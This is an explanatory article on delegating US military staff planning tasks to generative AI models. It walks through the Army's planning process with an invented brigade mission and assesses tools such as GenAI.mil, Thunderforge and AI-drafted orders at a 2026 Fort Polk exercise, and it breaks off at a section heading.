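# Generative AI for military planning: which staff tasks can safely be delegated

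## What does a planning staff do, and what could a model take over?

A military staff is the group of officers who gather information, make plans and write orders for a commander. They turn a decision such as "take that bridge" into routes, timetables, fuel estimates and a written order that several thousand people can act on. Since 2023, officers and researchers have proposed giving parts of this work to generative models. These are AI systems, usually large language models, that produce text, images or code from a written request called a prompt.

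The US Army plans by a seven-step method, the military decision-making process, which its *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) covers in nearly sixty pages. Two years later the Army moved the process and its order formats into a new planning manual, FM 5-0, according to its *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*. Divisions still plan this way before and during operations, according to the U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a paper on large-scale combat. US headquarters that combine several services have an equivalent, the Joint Planning Process, which the U.S. Army's *ALL ACCORDING TO PLAN* presents alongside the Army's own method. Planning can be slow. The same article reports that one war plan, OPLAN 1003, took 16 months to update and execute, largely because staffs had to transfer information from files into tactical systems.

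### One brigade, seven steps

Suppose a division orders its 2nd Brigade, about 4,000 soldiers, to seize a road bridge at the invented town of Aldin so that the rest of the division can cross the river. The order arrives at 0600 on Monday, and the attack begins 48 hours later, at 0600 on Wednesday.

In the first step, receipt of mission, the operations section alerts the staff, everyone collects maps and the division's order, and the executive officer draws up a planning timetable. As a rule the commander leaves at least two-thirds of the available time to subordinate units so they can make their own plans. The brigade may therefore use 16 of its 48 hours, and its battalions must have the finished order by 2200 on Monday. The U.S. Army also suggests setting aside a quarter of the time for surprises before dividing the rest, which would cut the brigade's share to 12 hours. The step ends with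 a warning order, a short notice that lets subordinate units start preparing before the full order arrives. This one contains only the type of operation, the general location, a first timeline, the division's mission, an outline of the enemy situation and any movement that must start at once.

From here on, every staff section continuously updates its running estimate, a record of the facts and assumptions in its field. In the Army's worked example, a brigade has 200,000 gallons of fuel on hand (the fact), so it can maneuver for only another 24 hours (the deduction). The staff should therefore request 400,000 more gallons and draw a limit of advance on the map in case the fuel does not come (the recommendation). The Center for Army Lessons Learned, which collects the Army's experience from exercises and operations, considers the conclusions and recommendations the most important part of an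 estimate because they drive the commander's decisions.

In mission analysis, the second step, the staff works out tasks, limits, facts, assumptions and risks before anyone proposes a solution. Officers comb the division's order for specified tasks, which it states, and derive implied tasks, which it leaves out but the mission requires. The division's order to seize the bridge, for example, implies that the brigade must find out whether the bridge will carry a tank. Specified tasks can also be hard to find, because a higher commander may put them in an annex or give them by word of mouth. The Army warns planners that an unstated assumption may prove more dangerous than a stated one that turns out wrong. The staff's analysis leads to a one-sentence mission statement (who, what, when, where and why), the commander's intent, which is the commander's own statement of the operation's purpose and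 end state, and a second warning order. Reconnaissance units treat this warning order as their operation order and set off on it, so a mistake in it can reach the field before the staff has a plan for the main attack.

During course of action development, the staff produces one or more candidate plans for accomplishing the mission, each with a map sketch and a written statement. The brigade might rush the bridge, or it might send its main force over a ford upstream and take the far bank from the side. Each plan must be within the unit's means, justify the likely losses and risks, solve the problem legally and ethically, differ from the other candidates, and be complete. Planners compare forces against historical minimum ratios (three to one for a deliberate attack) and then adjust for morale, leadership and similar factors, though the Army calls such comparisons "subjective at best".

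In the fourth step, course of action analysis, the staff usually war-games each candidate. The staff acts for its own side, the intelligence officer reacts as the enemy, and the staff adjusts. For a brigade, each turn covers six to eight hours of the operation. A moderately trained staff needs 30 to 45 minutes to lay out the starting positions, another 30 to 45 minutes for the first turn, and 30 minutes for each further turn. Three turns on each of two candidates would take 2nd Brigade four to five hours. Under the Army's rule of thumb, the first three steps take half of the 16 hours, which leaves only eight for the war games, the decision and writing the order.

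The main record of the war game is a synchronization matrix. Its columns are blocks of time and its rows are the enemy, each friendly unit and each supporting function, so one column shows what the engineers, the artillery and the fuel trucks are all doing between 0600 and noon. The U.S. Army advises staffs against filling in the whole matrix before the war game. If the plan changes, someone must correct every related cell, and any cell they miss will still show the old plan. The same caution applies to a model that can fill in two hundred cells in a few seconds.

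In course of action comparison, the staff scores the candidates against criteria the commander approved earlier and produces a decision matrix with a recommendation. The arithmetic can mislead. For example, if the staff simply ranks the candidates on fuel used and on casualties and adds up the ranks, a gallon of fuel may count as much as a casualty. In the sixth step, course of action approval, the commander chooses, changes or rejects the candidates and states how much risk to accept. The staff then sends a third warning order containing most of the plan.

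The last step is orders production. Much of this work involves converting earlier products into parts of the order. The statement of the chosen course of action becomes the concept of operations, the sketch becomes the map overlay, and the running estimates become the starting point for the annexes. Officers use their own knowledge to fill any gaps the war game left. They then check the order for contradictions, both within itself and with the orders of the division and the neighboring brigades. The commander reviews and signs it, and the battalion commanders brief it back to show they understand it.

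Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, reports that commanders and staffs at the Army's training centers are more successful when they have worked through the process beforehand. If a model takes over the early steps, officers may get less of that practice, and comparing drafting times would not reveal the loss.

### The operation order

The operation order gives subordinate units their instructions in five standard paragraphs. Outside the Army, the U.S. Air Force's *Five Paragraph Order Training Tool Guide* and the volunteer Civil Air Patrol also teach this format. In the table, the headings under execution, sustainment, and command and signal follow Wheaton College's *PSTX Template*, a form for trainee officers, and the examples continue the invented mission at Aldin.

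| Paragraph | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Situation | Enemy, friendly forces, terrain | An enemy company holds the east bank at Aldin, with tanks in reserve. 1st Brigade attacks on our left. |
| 2. Mission | Who, what, when, where, why | 2nd Brigade attacks at 0600 Wednesday to seize the Aldin bridge. This allows the division to cross the river. |
| 3. Execution | Commander's intent, concept of operations, tasks to units, coordinating instructions | 1st Battalion crosses at the ford and takes the east bank. 2nd Battalion stays west of phase line OAK until 0730. |
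| 4. Sustainment | Supply, transport, services, medical care | All vehicles refuel at assembly area ELM by 0200 Wednesday. The aid station is at the quarry. |
| 5. Command and signal | Location of the commander, succession, radio details | The commander moves with 1st Battalion; the executive officer is next in command. Units report crossing each phase line on the brigade net. |

Phase line OAK and assembly area ELM are control measures, which are named lines, points or areas on the map used to coordinate units. An attack can fail without them, even though they look like clerical detail. An exercise coach describes such a case in the U.S. Army's *Planning*. The commander of a British armored battle group issued an order that contained only his intent and graphics illustrating it. Both of his tank companies attacked hard and within that intent, but on a wide front, too far apart to support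 each other, and on a timeline that let the enemy defeat them one after the other. The mechanized infantry that followed was also lost.

That battle group needed a line on a map and a time, and both had to be the same in the text, the overlay and the matrix. Plausible prose about the purpose of the attack would not have helped. An order can therefore read well and still be useless, which matters a good deal when a language model drafts it, because these models are built to produce text that reads well.

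### How a generative model writes a draft

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts well which token comes next in an enormous body of text. To write a draft, the model takes the prompt, computes a probability for every token that could follow, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. At each position it draws from

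p(next token | prompt, draft so far),

and a finished operation order is the result of some thousands of such draws. Breaking Defense's *Beyond ChatGPT*, an article of September 2023 based on interviews with analysts at a US policy group, the Special Competitive Studies Project, puts the consequence plainly: the model has no awareness of external reality, only of statistical correlations among tokens. It can turn "a logistics plan for my battalion" into a checklist because its training text contained many checklists written by people.

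Since the model usually draws at random among likely tokens, the same request can produce different drafts. For *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft Copilot, then built on the now outdated GPT-4 Turbo, which documents it could usefully summarize for the military. When they repeated the conversation on another day, they got a different list for no apparent reason. Such variation hardly matters for brainstorming, but it may matter a lot if two battalions each ask for a summary of the same brigade order.

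A general model's training data does not include Monday's order from the division. The staff can supply it by pasting the document into the prompt or by using retrieval, in which search software finds passages that seem relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt automatically. The model then conditions each draw on the supplied text, which makes the grid references and unit names in the order much more likely to appear than invented ones. The model's internal numbers stay the same. The staff can also check the draft against the supplied text.

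*How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023) describes an early trial of Hermes, an experimental model that a team from the company Scale AI prepared for an exercise at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting. The team loaded it with military doctrine, including the adversary's, along with open-source intelligence and academic work on deterrence. Students could ask what a joint blockade is, or how a given country employs diesel submarines, and Jensen and Tadross judged the model "outstanding" at such questions of doctrine. They added that the language models of early 2023 tended to struggle with distances and counting. Their evidence for Hermes was informal, since the designers logged the students' questions and talked to the students but had no comparison group.

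Giving a model source documents makes hallucination rarer but does not eliminate it. A hallucination is fluent output that the sources do not support, and the model generates it the same way it generates everything else. Suppose the division's order omits the fuel allocation. The format of an operation order still calls for a figure in paragraph 4, and the training text nearly always had a number there, so the model is likely to write one. Jensen and Tadross cite a civilian parallel, in which journalists had a model write a quarterly report for the carmaker Tesla and got a well-written document with random profit figures. Retrieval can also fetch last week's order instead of today's, in which case the draft accurately reflects the wrong source. A draft can also have an omission, meaning it lacks something a sound staff product should contain. Omissions are harder to notice than invented numbers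 because there is nothing on the page for a reader to question.

Two other kinds of software come into planning. An agent is a generative model that works through several steps and uses tools such as search, databases or map software: it writes a request to a tool, receives the result as new text, and goes on from there. Justin Lynch, a former Army officer among the analysts whom Breaking Defense interviewed, saw a use for this in command posts, where staff officers have access to hundreds of databases and tools and time to learn only a few. A solver is conventional software that finds the best answer to a precisely stated problem. Give it a road network in which each stretch of road e has a travel time c(e), and it finds the path P from depot to assembly area with the smallest total

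Σ c(e), summed over every e in P,

while leaving out any bridge too weak for the trucks. If no path exists, it reports that. The guarantee covers only the problem as stated, however, and if nobody entered the weight limit of the Aldin bridge, the solver will send tanks across it.

A language-model agent can turn an officer's sentence into inputs for a solver, run the solver, and write up the answer as a paragraph of the order. The arithmetic is then sound, but someone still needs to check that the inputs match the officer's sentence and that the paragraph matches the solver's answer. For logistics, Johansson and Riihonen thought that language models would need to be connected to other tools and, used alone, suited text analysis, question answering and documentation.

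### The early proposals

In the spring of 2023, the students used Hermes mainly as a reference work they could question. It helped them explore a problem and refine their ideas, but the plans remained their own. Jensen and Tadross insisted that showing a model's answer to be false "is still a human responsibility".

By September the proposal had grown, and the analysts from the Special Competitive Studies Project wanted the Pentagon to explore models that would draft complete operational plans but not execute them. They sorted the uses into three tiers, from nearest to most distant. The first was content generation, such as summaries of intelligence reports or supply inventories, and the second was the orchestration of many databases and tools. The third was what they called agentic AI, which might organize supply convoys under strict controls but would not launch lethal drone swarms. Lynch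 worried less that a machine would disobey orders than that it would act on words not meant as orders. He called this the Thomas Becket problem, after the archbishop whom knights murdered in 1170 because they took a king's angry outburst for an instruction.

Their case for saving time rested on one claim, that a person checks a draft much faster than he writes one. Breaking Defense reports no measurement to support it. The claim is plausible for errors visible on the page, such as a wrong date or a misnamed unit, but much weaker for omissions. To notice that a draft lacks the implied task of checking the bridge's load limit, an officer has to derive that task himself, which means doing a good part of the mission analysis that the draft was meant to spare him.

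Goecks and Waytowich of the Army Research Laboratory turned the idea into working software in *COA-GPT* (2024). Their prompt gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts of doctrine on forms of maneuver and on offensive and defensive tasks, followed by the mission, the terrain and a list of every unit with its coordinates. Within seconds the model returned candidate courses of action, each with a name, a short description and one command for each friendly unit. A person could ask for changes in plain English. They tested the system in a version of the computer game StarCraft II, adapted to represent an armored task force attacking across a river with four bridges. Once a person had approved the plan, its commands ran directly in the game, and each unit followed its command until the battle ended or a new plan arrived. To keep the comparison fair, the human feedback was the same two instructions every time,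 so the experiment did not test whether a reviewer would spot a bad plan. The system has since become a testbed that soldiers tried at Fort Irwin in July 2026, directing it partly by drawing on a shared map, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026).

In the summer of 2025, Barlow and Bender (2025) gave a more everyday list in *Innovating Defense*, published in the Army's *Infantry* magazine. They named planning routes, writing operation orders and drafting memoranda as "futuristic applications" of generative AI. The writers, a second lieutenant and a West Point cadet, spoke only for themselves and offered no tests. Near the end, they disclosed that ChatGPT had written their introduction in about 30 seconds. Their list is useful mainly because the three tasks are very different.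 A memorandum is prose, a route is a calculation over a map, and an operation order is prose that must state the results of many calculations and decisions without altering them.

### Three degrees of delegation

"The staff uses AI to write orders" can describe quite different arrangements, depending on what a person does with the model's output before it is used.

Under the most cautious arrangement, the model drafts and a person rewrites. The logistics officer at Aldin has a model draft a sustainment paragraph, then writes her own version while consulting the draft, checking each figure against her running estimate. She needs her own view of the problem to do this, and she saves less time than under any other arrangement. The students who worked with Hermes used it in roughly this way.

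Alternatively, the model drafts and a person approves. The officer reads the paragraph and accepts it, corrects it or sends it back, and any error she misses goes out in the order. COA-GPT worked like this up to the point of approval, and the analysts of 2023 had the same arrangement in mind for battle plans. Headquarters already work in a similar way. Commanders sign orders that their staffs wrote, and they normally do not sign the attachments, though the U.S. Army tells them to review these first. At brigade level and below, commanders write their own intent, while at higher levels the staff may draft it for the commander to approve or edit. But a commander who doubts a fuel figure can ask the officer who worked it out. If he asks a model, he gets newly generated text, which may not reflect how the figure was produced.

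In the remaining arrangement, nobody reads the model's output before a person or a system acts on it. An agent that books supply convoys by itself would be a clear case. A less obvious one is an automatic summary of incoming reports that feeds the intelligence section's running estimate. Other officers draw their assumptions from that estimate, so unread model text enters the plan even though no one has delegated a decision.

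A task can also shift from one arrangement to another without anyone deciding it should. If a brigade's order is due at 2200 and an officer receives a forty-page draft at 2150 and signs it at 2155, the officer has put the model's output straight into use, whatever the unit's procedure calls the arrangement.

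## Which planning tasks already go to generative AI?

US military staffs now routinely use generative models to search, summarize and draft documents. Models that propose courses of action or assemble whole plans are mostly still in trials, at a few large headquarters and in schools. During the 2026 war with Iran, one command used new AI tools in live operations to summarize diplomatic cables and report on cargo movements. Officials usually report how many people use the tools and how many hours they save, but these figures are little help in assessing errors.

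### Office work on GenAI.mil

The Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a web portal to commercial models, in December 2025 for its 3 million service members, civilians and contractors. At first it offered only Google's Gemini. On August 31, 2026, the Department added ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, and Grok from Starshield AI, as Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reported. (The Department's own announcements now carry the name Department of War, which President Trump gave it by executive order in 2025. A legal change of name would need an act of Congress.)

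The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* counted a million users of the portal after two months. An official quoted in Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, said that 1.7 million people had used it by September 2026, about half a million of them nearly every day. The same official recalled that only about 80,000 people in the Department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began. A day after Harper's article, Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported another official's weekly figure, which exceeds Harper's total for the portal's whole life. The two officials must have been counting different things. A count of users also doesn't distinguish an officer who drafts an annex from a clerk who fills in a travel form.

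For planners, the portal's security clearance matters more than its size. GenAI.mil may handle controlled unclassified information, which *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) describes as sensitive material that needs safeguards but is not classified. The matching cloud standard, Impact Level 5, is the highest for unclassified data. An order for a real attack would normally be classified, so the 2nd Brigade of the invented Aldin mission could not paste the division's order into the portal. The brigade could use the portal to ask about doctrine, draft orders for an unclassified exercise or tidy up maintenance reports.

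That restriction is loosening. The Department plans to put the same kind of models on its secret and top-secret networks, and in May 2026 it signed agreements to do so with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (2026). Some classified systems already run commercial models. One is Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence, sensor and movement data on one screen.

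The Department of War's launch announcement for ChatGPT Mil lists planning and logistics, along with policy and administration, as "document-heavy unclassified work" that the tool supports, so the Department expects planners to use it. An official who spoke to Nextgov for *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) preferred Gemini for searching sources and ChatGPT for writing. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* suggests that users can now get "a first, second and third opinion". Comparing answers helps catch one model's mistake, but it is less useful for errors that all three share, such as those caused by a fact missing from the prompt.

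By June 2026, officials were openly pleased about using GenAI.mil to generate reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). A month earlier, Cameron Stanley, the Department's chief digital and AI officer, had told a House subcommittee that agents on the portal search the US Code to meet legislative requirements "in record time". In the same sentence of his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), he mentioned agents that give real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict. A planner who asks whether a unit may shell a building near a hospital is no longer doing office work, even though the tool is the same.

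How freely people can build such agents is unclear. An official said in April that the workforce had created 100,000 of them, while Stanley counted over 60,000 deployed in May. Yet one GenAI.mil user quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) could not build agents or connect the portal to an inbox, and said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid subscription to Anthropic's Claude. Another official had ordered subordinates to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it into the office. The order was meant to make them learn, and it may well do so, but it also requires them to use a model on tasks where they see no use for one.

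Claude is absent from the portal because of a contract dispute. Anthropic wanted terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Department insisted on terms allowing any lawful use, and then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district judge ruled against the designation in August 2026, and a second case was still pending in September. By then the Department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other vendors' models, so officers who had learned where one model tends to go wrong had to start again with another. The Department's technology chief told Vincent that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster, but neither remark is about accuracy.

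The portal's task force has also placed technical experts in operational units, including the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, to streamline their workflows, according to Collins (2026) in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force*.

### Thunderforge and the figure of 36%

Thunderforge is the best-known American attempt to use generative models for planning itself. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, chose Scale AI to lead the prototype in March 2025. Its first users were Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, each of which plans for a region of the world. Microsoft supplies language models, and the weapons maker Anduril supplies its Lattice software for modeling and simulation. Scale AI said its agents would always work under human oversight.

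The unit stated its intentions in a passage quoted by DefenseScoop (2025), promising "AI-assisted planning capabilities, decision support tools, and automated workflows". Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) adds that the tools were to automate staff processes, help draft plans and war-game courses of action. Those uses cover most of the planning process, from first reading a mission to comparing candidate plans. Three months later, Indo-Pacific Command was about to try Thunderforge in the second half of Pacific Sentry, an annual tabletop exercise in which its headquarters staff plays against a simulated enemy. In Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025), the command's director of requirements and resources said that Thunderforge would combine reasoning models with agents, simulation and the assessment of courses of action.

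The claim that Thunderforge makes planning 36% faster comes from its vendor, Scale AI. *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page that advertises the company's e-book to military staffs, promises to cut "strategic and operational planning time" by that amount. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, reports a narrower result from tests by "a leading defense research organization", in which planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with output of equal or higher quality. Neither page names the organization, states how many teams took part, or explains who judged the quality and by what standard.

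If 2nd Brigade spends five of its 16 planning hours on mission analysis, cutting those five hours by 36% saves an hour and 48 minutes. That is about 11% of its planning time, far less than 36%. The saving would still be useful, because the brigade could run another war-game turn or give the time to its battalions. But if documents earned higher quality scores for being clear and looking complete, the scores could have failed to reflect the omissions that a hurried team is most likely to make.

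The digest also reports that agents can build a simulation scenario in hours, a job that used to take specialists weeks of coding. This may matter more than the 36%. Staffs often war-game only a few candidate plans because each one takes so long to set up, so faster setup could let them test more plans before choosing one.

Other planning tools are at a similar stage. An Army brigade has tried a model during a training rotation at Fort Polk, and Indo-Pacific Command is developing a Joint Sustainment Decision Tool, which Stanley describes as an AI layer for decisions on supply and risk. Special Operations Command agreed in October 2026 to pay the startup Smack Technologies up to $7.5 million for a prototype of its Omega system. Omega generates a plan that links objectives to the tactics for reaching them and the tasks within each tactic, and a commander can repair the plan when circumstances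 change.

Smack's Omega is a borderline case of generative AI. The company's founder told Vincent (2026), in *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype*, that Omega relies on many small specialized models, classical planning algorithms and reinforcement learning, in which software improves a strategy by trial and error. A large language model has only a narrow role in a few places. This is the company's description of its own product, but the design makes sense. A plan made of linked tasks needs software that gives the same answer each time and lets a person trace how it reached that answer, and classical algorithms do both. Readers cannot tell from the phrase "AI planning tool" in a contract announcement how much of the plan a language model writes.

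### Where students chose to use a model

The most informative account of how planners use generative AI is *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), by a faculty member and a graduate of the Marine Corps Command and Staff College. In the 2024–25 academic year, the college ran five planning exercises and, in four of them, gave a small number of students a tool that could work with different language models. The paper draws on surveys of the students and the vendor's usage records.

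Students used the tool most during mission analysis, early in the process, and less as planning went on. Chapa and Cantu's explanation is that mission analysis calls for many ideas, which a model produces easily, whereas later steps narrow them down. Another possible reason is that by the time a team compares courses of action, it has made dozens of decisions, many of them aloud, and the model has only those that somebody typed in. Chapa and Cantu also noticed that students tended to settle questions by asking one another instead of using the tool. Inexperience played a part too, since most students struggled to get useful output and their enthusiasm turned to frustration.

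The few students who kept using the model in later steps rated its answers more highly. They may have become better at prompting, but they may also have liked the tool from the start. Chapa and Cantu acknowledge that the group was self-selecting.

Students also used the model more when they worked outside their own specialty. An Army artillery officer was much more eager to consult it when the exercise made him a sustainment or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, many students held jobs they knew from their careers, and they often found the model's answers redundant. Chapa and Cantu think this makes sense, because a model is better at giving students basic knowledge of an unfamiliar field than advanced knowledge of their own.

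Using a model for work in an unfamiliar field is a sensible way to learn, but it makes delegation awkward. An artillery officer would probably spot a wrong firing range, but is much less likely to notice that a sustainment estimate leaves out fuel for the recovery vehicles. If officers use models most in fields they do not know, errors will concentrate where the reviewer is weakest. A brigade can reduce this risk by having its logistics officer read any logistics draft by someone outside the field, if one is available and has time.

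Chapa and Cantu recommend giving planning teams prompt templates and fixed checkpoints rather than leaving the choice to individuals. At these checkpoints, for example in mission analysis, course of action comparison and risk assessment, members must compare their own analysis with the model's. This keeps a human analysis in the process, unlike a rule that a model must write the first draft. It is not yet clear whether this approach improves plans. The college did not judge success by the quality of the plans, and usage records do not measure it.

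### Agent Network

On June 25, 2026, the Department of War announced Agent Network, a set of agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The Department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* names the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America as partners, and Palantir and Lumbra, a newer company, as contractors. Most of the announcement is about targeting, but the Department's AI office, the CDAO, gives the program's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and MeriTalk reports that human-supervised agents are also meant to support operational planning. The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, but its programs continue under the new name, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence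 Office'* (2026).

According to the announcement, the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and commanders remain in charge of every decision. This assurance covers only part of planning, because an agent that turns reports into a short list of options has already discounted some reports and left out some possibilities. The commander chooses freely from that list, much as he would from the courses of action his staff presents. He can question his staff about a missing option, but he has little opportunity to ask about one when a list arrives in seconds and calls for a quick choice.

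The Department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. Its announcement contains no schedule, pass mark or named tester. It also leaves open whether evaluators will check for options the agents miss, which would require people to work through the same reports independently.

Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) reports several doubts about agentic AI. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argues from the theory of computation. A language model performs at most k operations for each token it writes, so it performs at most k × t operations in writing t tokens. If a task needs more, the model's answer cannot come from a complete calculation. The argument is sound for a model working alone, but writing more tokens raises the limit, and an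 agent can pass a hard calculation to a solver. The argument is therefore better read as advice on how to build such a system than as proof that agents cannot plan.

The more practical worry is supervision. An intelligence security official in the Department, who was not part of the program, described great enthusiasm for building agents but said that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge. The official thought governing all of them would be nearly impossible. The problem extends well beyond Agent Network, since GenAI.mil already has tens of thousands of agents.

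### Tools used in operations

During the Iran war, US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo worldwide, put data specialists on its operations floor for the first time and had them build tools for whatever problems the staff brought. They had 24 hours to deliver a first working version of each tool. The command's AI chief, Ryan Samuelson, told Vincent (2026, *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*) that they made about 33 applications inside Maven in two weeks and that some remain in use.

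One application read State Department cables and summarized those likely to affect the command, such as cables on bases or on permission to fly over a country. Previously, people had to sift through hundreds of pages. Because the tool also selected which cables to summarize, it could leave out one that withdrew overflight permission, and the command's political adviser would have no reason to look for it.

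Another produced a daily account of movements. Each morning the commander could ask what had happened in the past 24 hours and get an answer in about 15 seconds, including how many movements were late. Samuelson estimates that a team of four or five people used to spend hours on this. Maven links its data to records of actual aircraft and cargo, so conventional software can count the late flights and leave only the wording to a language model.

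The old team added up flights, but its members also saw the same records every day and may have noticed when a figure looked wrong or a base had stopped reporting. When the commander asks the software directly, he is the first person to read the answer, and he probably knows less about the data than anyone on that team did. As a remedy, one of the former analysts could check a sample of the summaries against the records and count the errors.

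### Outside the United States

Allied and rival forces are also moving toward using generative AI for planning, but there is little public evidence of what their planners delegate to it. Stanley's testimony mentions Sky Blue, a digital environment that the United States, NATO and the European Union share to coordinate training and security assistance for Ukraine, and Koravai, a coalition registry of weapons, training and logistics. He presents both as examples of AI-enabled work with European Command, but does not indicate that a generative model drafts any of the plans.

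NATO bought its own version of Maven from Palantir in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which plans and conducts the alliance's operations. The software includes large language models. Britain's Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir that September and listed military planning among its aims. In China, researchers, some from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, described a model in 2024 called ChatBIT, which they had adapted from Meta's freely downloadable Llama to answer military questions. They hoped to use it for operational decisions.

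A purchase, a partnership and a research prototype are weaker evidence than the American record, which itself includes few tests. NATO's purchase shows that its staffs have access to language models inside a planning system, but not which steps they delegate to the models or who checks the results. ChatBIT shows what some Chinese military researchers wanted to build, but does not establish that a headquarters relies on it.

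## How reliably can a model draft an operation order?

A generative model can turn a spoken plan into a correctly formatted draft of a brigade order in about half an hour. An Army brigade used this method during an April 2026 exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, and produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each. Its officers found errors in the drafts that could have led American units to fire on one another. They did not publish a count of these errors, so the exercise is much better evidence of speed than of reliability.

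The unit was the 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, on a rotation at the Joint Readiness Training Center, where visiting brigades fight a resident opposing force called Geronimo. Three captains on the brigade's staff describe the planning in *Artificial Staff, Human Command* (Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, 2026), which they wrote for West Point's Modern War Institute. Their commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, took reporters' questions about the rotation in June, and Wright (2026) published the transcript in *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*.

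### From a headset to a written order

When the division's order arrived, the staff loaded it and its supporting documents into an AI tool, which listed specified and implied tasks, constraints, command relationships and deadlines. Officers checked the list, and the brigade sent out its warning order. The captains said this was faster and less prone to error than scanning by hand, although they do not report comparing the two. A second tool prepared a structured draft for mission analysis. The officers then worked out the course of action themselves at the map because the brigade had decided not to use AI for that step.

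In the twelfth hour of one planning cycle, the lead plans officer talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes. He covered, in order, terrain, routes, phase lines, objectives, positions from which some units would support others by fire, and possible branches of the plan. The intelligence and fire support officers added details from their own fields, and a transcription tool captured the whole discussion. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool set up for Army order formats had produced a first draft of the brigade order from the transcript.

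Bell said the brigade had trained its language models on Army, joint and division doctrine and on its own formats, and that each staff section had built its own bot. DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026) describes the staff as feeding doctrine into the models, so "trained" may mean only that the staff gave the models documents to consult.

Drafting from a transcript is a sensible job for a language model. In a normal headquarters, someone takes notes on the concept, someone interprets them, and someone else turns them into doctrinal prose, so the commander's meaning can get lost along the way. Here the model had a full record of the words. Each sentence of the draft should have a counterpart in the transcript, so an officer can check one against the other. An officer has no such record to check when a model has to invent a plan from the mission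 alone.

The transcript does not capture gestures, though. If someone points at a map and says "then Second Battalion swings round here", the recording doesn't show where he pointed, so the model has to leave the location blank or guess it. That could be one source of invented locations, but the captains do not trace any error to its cause.

Once the brigade had a scheme of maneuver, it used AI to draft further warning orders, build timelines and produce first versions of the synchronization matrix. Each later change to the plan affects several of these products, and staffs work hard to keep them consistent. A model can rewrite them all in minutes if everyone agrees which version of the plan is current. Lajeunesse and colleagues want a single authoritative version, version control and a named person to validate each kind of product. They think a brigade that adopts AI without these measures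 is worse off than one that does not adopt it.

The brigade's executive officer used a model differently, to think up awkward questions for the staff to answer at the synchronization meeting. Examples included what the brigade's biggest vulnerability was during a forward passage of lines, when one unit moves through another's positions to attack, and what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. Errors do little harm here, because a foolish question takes up only a minute of the meeting and nothing from it goes into the order unless an officer puts it there.

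### What the times show

The captains say 23 hours meets the rule that leaves two-thirds of the time to subordinate units, so each mission must have allowed about 69 hours or more. The fictional 2nd Brigade at Aldin has 48 hours before its attack, so it would have to finish within 16 hours, which is seven hours faster.

Writing the first draft took little of the 23 hours. If the plans officer began speaking around hour twelve and the draft took fifty minutes, roughly ten hours remained until the order was finished. The captains do not break those hours down. Bell said the staff spent a little over four hours on war-gaming, on average, and that faster mission analysis and order writing had made room for it. Four hours is about what the Army's planning times require for two candidate plans, so the staff used AI more to do the process properly than to shorten it.

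Lajeunesse and colleagues write that the brigade published a complete warning order within an hour of receiving the division's order, while Bell said that the brigade could issue one in under half an hour. Both can be true if the captains gave an upper limit and Bell described a fast case. Neither account gives a time for other brigades, or for this one before it had the tools, so the time saved is unknown.

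Bell said his brigade's full defensive order was ready 72 hours before brigades at the center usually publish theirs, which is about when Geronimo's reconnaissance sets out. (Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* says the battalions finished 72 hours early, but in the transcript Bell is talking about the brigade's order.) The battalions had time to put in every planned obstacle, rehearse, and then add more. Their defense held through three chemical attacks and an attempt to breach it with robots.

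It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the drafting tools, because a well-drilled staff that isn't under attack will write orders quickly with or without a language model. The same brigade arrived with more than 500 drones and hid its command posts so well that Geronimo never found them, which let the staff plan without interruption. It had also spent a year preparing to use AI in its planning.

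### The errors, and the missing count

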